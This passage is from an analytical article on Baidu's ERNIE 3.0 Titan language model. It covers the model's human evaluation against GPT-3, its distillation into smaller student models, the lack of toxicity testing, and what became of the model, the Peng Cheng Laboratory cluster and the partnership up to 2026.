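Benchmarks with fixed answers are a poor measure of how well a model writes, so the team also collected 467 prompts for 13 tasks, including dialogue, poetry, recipes and news summaries. Annotators scored the outputs from 0 to 2 for coherence and fluency, and also for accuracy on the four tasks with a correct answer (118 of the prompts).

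ERNIE 3.0 Titan had the highest average scores, with 1.69 for coherence, 1.53 for fluency and 1.09 for accuracy. ERNIE 3.0 came second with 1.56, 1.26 and 0.88, ahead of PanGu-α with 1.38, 0.98 and 0.58. But annotators found ERNIE 3.0 more coherent than Titan in dialogue, and they rated the poems of the far smaller CPM-1 slightly higher than Titan's for both coherence and fluency.

The reasoning scores are the most informative. On 30 reasoning questions, ERNIE 3.0 Titan's answers averaged 1.90 out of 2 for coherence and 1.93 for fluency, but 0.37 for accuracy, compared with 0.23 for ERNIE 3.0. Titan's accuracy score amounts to 11 of a possible 60 points, so at most five of its answers can have been fully correct. The model could therefore write relevant, natural answers that were wrong, and a classifier trained to recognise natural text is likely to miss such errors.

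To compare the model with GPT-3, the team removed the prompts that required knowledge of Chinese history, geography or culture, leaving 346. ERNIE 3.0 Titan averaged 1.66, 1.50 and 1.09 on the three measures, and GPT-3 averaged 1.07, 0.92 and 0.72. The widest gap was in summarising news, where ERNIE 3.0 Titan scored 1.57 for coherence and GPT-3 scored 0.46. In reasoning, the two models' accuracy was almost equal, at 0.37 and 0.30, a total difference of two points over 30 questions.

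Removing questions about China made the comparison fairer, but the language of the prompts may matter more. Sun and colleagues do not specify whether they translated these prompts for GPT-3, whose training data was overwhelmingly English. If they used Chinese, the ratings partly measure how well GPT-3 handled a language it had seen little of. They did translate the questions into English for a separate test on a subset of CKBQA, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan still scored higher, with 22.84 per cent against GPT-3's 14.76. Both comparisons were zero-shot, although GPT-3 was known largely for what it could do when given a few examples.

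The ratings have other weaknesses. The team chose the prompts itself, and it does not report how many annotators took part, how often they agreed or whether they knew which model had written each text. The published table also seems to contain a copying error, because CPM-1's three scores for factual questions are identical to ERNIE 3.0's and don't fit CPM-1's own averages. This doesn't affect ERNIE 3.0 Titan's scores, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences.

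### Distilling the model

ERNIE 3.0 Titan was too large to run on a single Nvidia A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, so most companies could not have used it directly. Distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher), offered a cheaper way to benefit from it. Developers normally finish training the teacher and then run it again over a large amount of text so that the student can learn from its outputs.

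Sun and colleagues trained the students at the same time as the teacher, which avoided the extra run. After each step of the teacher's training, they updated the students to match its current behaviour more closely, using results the teacher had already calculated. The students' errors did not affect the teacher, and one teacher could train several students. The team presents the method as a way to reduce carbon emissions but gives no energy figures.

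Earlier research had found that very small students learn poorly from very large teachers. The team therefore put a 24-layer network, which it called a teacher assistant, between them. The students learned to reproduce attention patterns, which are the weights a network gives to other tokens when it processes a token. The team compared the patterns using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

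Corrections travel backwards through a network, so matching the attention pattern in each student's last layer would have left that layer's feed-forward part, which comes after the attention, untrained. The team therefore added one more layer on top during distillation and removed it afterwards.

The five students had between 14 million and 110 million parameters. The best, with 12 layers, averaged 87.28 on five language-understanding tasks, compared with 85.45 for Baidu's earlier ERNIE 2.0 and 83.11 for Google's BERT with the same number of layers and the same width. A student with six layers averaged 85.61 and ran twice as fast as these 12-layer models. The smallest ran 8.5 times as fast as BERT but averaged 80.40.

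A reduction of 99.98 per cent would leave about 52 million parameters, which is within the students' size range but less than half the size of the best student. Whether performance was "comparable" depends on the task. On the test set of LCQMC, which measures how well a model can tell whether two questions mean the same thing, the teacher scored 90.55, the best student 88.84 and the faster six-layer student 87.53. For a task like this, a company would lose little by using the small model.

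But the team tested the students only after fine-tuning, and did not test them on any of the writing or zero-shot tasks where the large model had made its clearest gains. It also did not distil a student from the smaller ERNIE 3.0 for comparison. The students' good results may therefore come more from Baidu's training data and distillation method than from the size of the teacher.

### Toxicity, bias and misuse

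Sun and colleagues report no tests for toxicity, bias or misuse. Their benchmarks measure whether the model completes a task correctly, and their annotators scored coherence, fluency and accuracy, so a fluent insult or convincing propaganda could have received high marks. Sun and colleagues cite a study of AI-generated text as a tool of misinformation, in which 72 per cent of one group of readers judged articles by GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to be credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. They present this as a promising result for credible writing and do not discuss the danger of misinformation.

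Gao Wen addressed the dangers of more advanced AI elsewhere. He was the last of seven authors on *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a Chinese paper funded by the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Liu and colleagues warn of models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness beyond human control. They recommend interpretable models, strict limits on a system's basic values, and international cooperation.

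## What became of the model, the cluster and the partnership, 2022 to 2026

### Access to ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Baidu offered its ERNIE models to outside users through its online Wenxin platform. When Ding and Xiao applied for access to large Chinese models in January 2023, they found only four open to the public, counting Wenxin as one. They don't say whether Wenxin's users could use ERNIE 3.0 Titan or only smaller ERNIE models, and they mention no way to download Titan's parameters. Few people could have used a download, because the parameters take up 520 gigabytes at two bytes each. That would fill 13 A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory each, and a typical server holds eight.

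The developers of two of the other models, Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B, asked applicants about their background and how they planned to use the model. Baidu did not screen users this way. Its terms of service prohibited harmful content and disclaimed responsibility for what the models wrote. This left users largely responsible for preventing misuse, although Baidu's team had published no toxicity or bias tests for ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

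The model's design also dated quickly. In March 2022 Google's sister company DeepMind presented Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that outperformed much larger ones because DeepMind had trained it on far more text. Ding and Xiao report that the race for size abated after that. The rule of six operations per parameter for each token shows how much this result matters for ERNIE 3.0 Titan:

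Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

That equals the lower estimate for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which assumes 375 billion tokens. If that estimate is right, DeepMind's findings suggest that Baidu and the laboratory would have got a better model by making it about a quarter as large and training it on nearly four times as much text. The smaller model would also have been much cheaper to run.

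### From ERNIE Bot to ERNIE 5.0

Baidu launched its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baidu said the chatbot was based on its ERNIE language model, but it had used that name for several generations of models, so the description doesn't show whether ERNIE Bot contained any of ERNIE 3.0 Titan's parameters or only drew on the same methods and data.

The first eight approved Chinese models, led by ERNIE Bot, were not released to the general public until August 2023. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the late start to heavy regulation. The Chinese state, which had helped Baidu train a large model in 2021, thus slowed the release of the company's chatbot in 2023.

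Baidu later released ERNIE 4.5, a family of open-weight models whose parameters anyone can download. It also offers a chat demo of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

ERNIE 5.0 followed in November 2025 and shares little with ERNIE 3.0 Titan apart from the name. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network, trained from scratch, that handles text, images, audio and video. The network is extremely sparse, activating only a few of its many "experts", or sub-networks, for each token.

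One idea in ERNIE 5.0 does resemble the earlier work. The Titan team trained small student models alongside the large one to avoid a separate distillation run. Wang and colleagues also get smaller models from a single training run, but theirs are parts of the large network, with fewer layers or experts. A developer can choose one that fits the available memory and time.

The technical report's 438 authors include Yu Sun and Shuohuan Wang, two of the ERNIE 3.0 Titan paper's three lead authors, but none of that paper's four authors from Peng Cheng Laboratory. This suggests that Baidu's team continued the ERNIE line without those researchers, though the laboratory could have helped in ways that did not earn authorship.

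### Baidu's own chips

Baidu already had a chip business when it trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan on Huawei's hardware. Baidu began developing chips in 2011 and turned the business into a separate company, Kunlunxin, in 2021. *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year* (Liu, 2025) puts Baidu's stake in Kunlunxin at 59.45 per cent.

By November 2025 Baidu's P800 chips handled the vast majority of its inference, the work of running finished models for users. Shen Dou, the head of its cloud business, said that a cluster of 5,000 P800s had also trained a multimodal model, one that works with more than text, and that Baidu was expanding the cluster to over 10,000 chips. The model, which Liu does not name, may have been Qianfan-VL, a model for images and text that Baidu promotes on Hugging Face as an achievement "with Domestic Chips". Baidu's cluster now had more Chinese chips than Cloud Brain II, the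 4,096-chip cluster it had used in Shenzhen.

Fan (2025), in *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips*, reported that Baidu planned two successors: the M100, due in early 2026, for large-scale inference, and the M300, due in early 2027, for training and running very large multimodal models. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told Fan that these plans were pivotal in reducing Baidu's reliance on foreign GPUs.

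Kunlunxin and Huawei also compete for customers. China Mobile, the state-owned telecom operator, has built large clusters of Ascend chips, but in August 2025 Baidu won a China Mobile procurement contest with servers that use Kunlun chips. Baidu therefore has less reason than in 2021 to promote Ascend, although PaddlePaddle still benefits from running on as many kinds of chip as possible.

### Cloud Brain III and the national award

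Peng Cheng Laboratory continued to expand its computing capacity. 南方日报's *首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026) reports that the Cloud Brain project had 100 petaFLOPS in 2018 and 1,000 in 2020, and would have 16,000 once the laboratory completed Cloud Brain III, which it expected to do in 2026. At least part of the new machine was running by June, when it ranked first in both the overall and research lists of IO500, a benchmark of how fast a system reads and writes data.

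If the 16,000 petaFLOPS are again a peak at half precision, and a training run could sustain 30 per cent of that, the complete machine could train ERNIE 3.0 Titan in about two and a half days, compared with about 82 days on 1,920 of Cloud Brain II's chips. Both figures use the higher estimate of the computation needed for training.

The laboratory opens 70 per cent of Cloud Brain II's machine time to outside users, equivalent to about 2,870 chips running all the time. 南方日报 reports that the cluster has supported the training of nearly 1,000 Chinese models. If each had needed 46 days on 1,920 chips, the lower estimate for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the outside users' share would have been enough to train fewer than 70 between late 2020 and mid-2026, so most of the models must have been much smaller. It is unclear whether the 70 per cent rule already applied when Baidu used the cluster.

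Cloud Brain II is also the hub of a "China Computing Network" that connects more than 40 clusters with different kinds of hardware in over 20 cities. In 2022 the laboratory and Baidu worked on a related problem in *Nebula-I*, which connected one cluster from each of them. MERICS also reports that by 2025 developers were using Cloud Brain to deploy Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 on domestic chips.

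On 8 July 2026 the Cloud Brain project won a first-class National Science and Technology Progress Award. 钟 (2026), in *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓，广东这些高校和单位传捷报！*, lists the laboratory's partners as Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University, the speech technology company iFlytek and China's three big telecom operators. The nomination list from 深圳市 (Shenzhen) has the same eight organisations, including the laboratory, and 41 people, among them Gao Wen and Wei Zeng, who both co-wrote the ERNIE 3.0 Titan paper. Baidu isn't on the list, but its absence is weak evidence about its relations with the laboratory, because the award was for building the system and bringing it into industrial use, and Baidu was one of many users.

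The local newspaper Shenzhen Special Zone Daily (深圳特区报) credits the project of Peng Cheng Laboratory and its partners with a very large effect on industry:

- It served as a model for 25 computing centres, including those in Beijing and Wuhan.
- It led companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile to build more than ten clusters with 10,000 Ascend chips each.
- Shipments of the chips concerned have passed one million.
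- It has supported the training and use of more than half of China's large models.

The article doesn't explain how anyone measured these effects. Chinese companies also had other reasons to buy Huawei's chips, above all American restrictions on Nvidia's, so the laboratory can't take credit for all of the million. "Supported" is also a loose term. In Ding and Xiao's sample of 26 models from 2020 to 2022, the developers of only three reported training without Nvidia GPUs. Ding and Xiao seem to have counted ERNIE 3.0 Titan among the three, although their table also lists Nvidia chips for it. Ascend may well have become much more common since then, but the figure of more than half needs better evidence.

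### American restrictions on both partners

In May 2019, before Cloud Brain II existed, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. In May 2025 the department warned companies that using newer versions of Huawei's Ascend 910 could violate American export rules.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security added Peng Cheng Laboratory to its Entity List on 6 January 2025, three years after the announcement of ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Under the bureau's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), suppliers need a licence to provide the laboratory with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and officials presume they will refuse it. The bureau accused seven Chinese organisations, including the laboratory, of acquiring American products to support China's military modernisation, and of ties to activities that include developing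 hypersonic weapons and modelling weapons damage. It is unclear which of these activities the bureau attributed to the laboratory.

MERICS interprets the decision as a response to work that probably supports military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. It estimates that about 410 of the laboratory's scientists work in fields with likely military uses, such as networks for aerospace and unmanned systems. The restrictions probably harmed Cloud Brain less than they would have harmed a cluster of Nvidia chips, because the laboratory had already replaced its x86 processors with Huawei's.

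On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counts 65 additions that day, including Alibaba and the carmaker BYD. The law behind the list, Section 1260H, covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The listing bars Baidu from Pentagon contracts from 30 June 2026 but imposes no immediate sanctions, according to Stan's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (2026). Baidu rejected the decision and said there was "no credible justification" for it (Global Times, *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026).

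The Pentagon's list doesn't stop American companies from selling chips to Baidu, but separate export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips. Fan describes the tightening of those controls as the background to the new Kunlun chips.

### What each partner gained

Ding and Xiao see the laboratory as part of a change in how China pays for AI research. The government had traditionally given researchers grants through the National Natural Science Foundation. From 2017 it also set up large laboratories that pool money, staff and computing power and often fund or build models themselves. Ding and Xiao call this a "big science" approach and think it may suit large models, which are expensive to train.

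This description fits PanGu-α well, because the laboratory led the team, but it fits ERNIE 3.0 Titan less well. Baidu designed the model, wrote the software and employed 25 of the 29 authors, and Ding and Xiao themselves describe the laboratory's role as providing computing support. The project looks more like a company using a public research facility, with a few of the facility's scientists taking part.

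Baidu gained computing time, publicity and a version of PaddlePaddle that could train a very large model on Ascend chips. Ding and Xiao cite Baidu's emphasis on PaddlePaddle and Ascend as an example of companies advertising their brands through "technonationalism", the idea that technical achievements demonstrate a country's strength. The emphasis on Ascend was selective, since Baidu had also trained the model on American GPUs.

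Peng Cheng Laboratory could show that its cluster was useful for running more than Huawei's own software. Huawei was not a partner in the model, but it also benefited because users of a rival framework became potential customers for its chips.

Neither Baidu nor Peng Cheng Laboratory has explained in the papers or the announcement whether Baidu paid for its time on Cloud Brain II, how the laboratory chose Baidu over other applicants, or who owned the finished parameters. The joint name in the announcement suggested shared ownership, which is hard to reconcile with Baidu's later report to its investors.

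The sums were probably modest for a company of Baidu's size. Training entirely in Shenzhen, on 1,920 chips for 46 to 82 days, would have used 2.1 to 3.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of one dollar per chip-hour, that is two to four million dollars, compared with Baidu's 2021 revenue of nearly 20 billion dollars. The terms matter more for the public, which paid for the cluster, than they did for Baidu's finances.

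France handled a similar project much more openly. BigScience, an international group of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, trained the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM in 2022. It used 384 Nvidia A100s in Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. French research agencies granted the computing time, which BigScience valued at about three million euros. The group published the parameters that July under a licence that lets anyone download and use them, with restrictions on harmful uses. Taxpayers could therefore see roughly how much they had contributed, and researchers elsewhere could study the model. For ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the public can read about the design and test scores, but the value of the computing time is unknown, and users reached the model through Baidu's platform.

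### Whether Baidu needed the public cluster

It is tempting to conclude that the laboratory's cluster made ERNIE 3.0 Titan possible. Baidu had used only 384 V100s for ERNIE 3.0, and the largest GPU run in Ao and colleagues' paper used 512. With a theoretical peak of 125 teraFLOPS per chip, the efficiency of that run gives its actual speed:

512 × 125 teraFLOPS × 0.4865 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

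At that speed, training ERNIE 3.0 Titan would have taken about 220 days by the lower estimate and about 390 by the higher one. Only five months passed between the introduction of ERNIE 3.0 and the December announcement, so Baidu could not have completed either amount of training with 512 V100s. It might have managed a shorter run, since the model was still in training when the team tested it.

But Baidu could probably have found more GPUs. With 2,048 V100s at the same efficiency, the training would have taken 55 to 97 days. According to Ding and Xiao's table, the server maker Inspur used 2,128 GPUs for Yuan 1.0, a model of nearly the same size that it released in October 2021. Baidu was a much larger AI developer than Inspur and already had software that could split such a model over hundreds of GPUs. The public cluster therefore probably saved Baidu time and hardware, but the model is unlikely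 to have depended on it.

The work on Ascend was different because Baidu needed a large Ascend cluster to do it. Its engineers could hardly have learned from their own V100s how poorly a GPU layout suited Huawei's chips. This was probably the more valuable part of the collaboration for Baidu in 2021, but its later value is harder to judge. Adapting PaddlePaddle to unfamiliar chips may have helped with Kunlun, but Baidu had been developing its own chips for ten years by then and may have already learned much of this.
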